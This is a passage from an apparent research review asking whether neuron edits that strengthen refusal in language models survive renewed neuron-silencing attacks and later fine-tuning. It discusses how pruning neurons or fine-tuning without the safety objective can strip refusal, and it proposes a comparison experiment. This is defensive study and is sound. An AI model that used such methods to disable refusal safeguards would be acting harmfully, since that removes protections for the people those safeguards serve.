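There is no comparable evidence for edits that strengthen, hold or tune chosen neurons. Chu and colleagues, *Tripwire*, and Shi and colleagues tested their edited models against hostile prompts but not against a new search for neurons to silence.

### Later fine-tuning

None of these results shows that an edit survives later fine-tuning. Chu and colleagues call this an open question. *Tripwire*, Shi and colleagues, and Coalson and Hong did not test it either. The pruning tests in *No Single Neuron of Failure* silence neurons but do not train the model further.

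Gao and colleagues come closest, because their models learn a new task while the defence is in place. But the defence protects a model only if whoever fine-tunes it includes the safety objective, and someone who downloads the finished weights can leave that objective out.

Earlier results give reason to doubt that edited refusal would survive later fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues couldn't preserve refusal by freezing safety-critical weights, except under very light fine-tuning, and Zhao and colleagues could only partly protect it from training on arithmetic. Spreading refusal over more neurons might help, since later training would have more to undo, but it might not if a small change can weaken all of them together. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning an edited model and one with ordinary safety training on the same harmless data, then comparing how often each model refuses and how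 many neurons they must silence to stop it from refusing.
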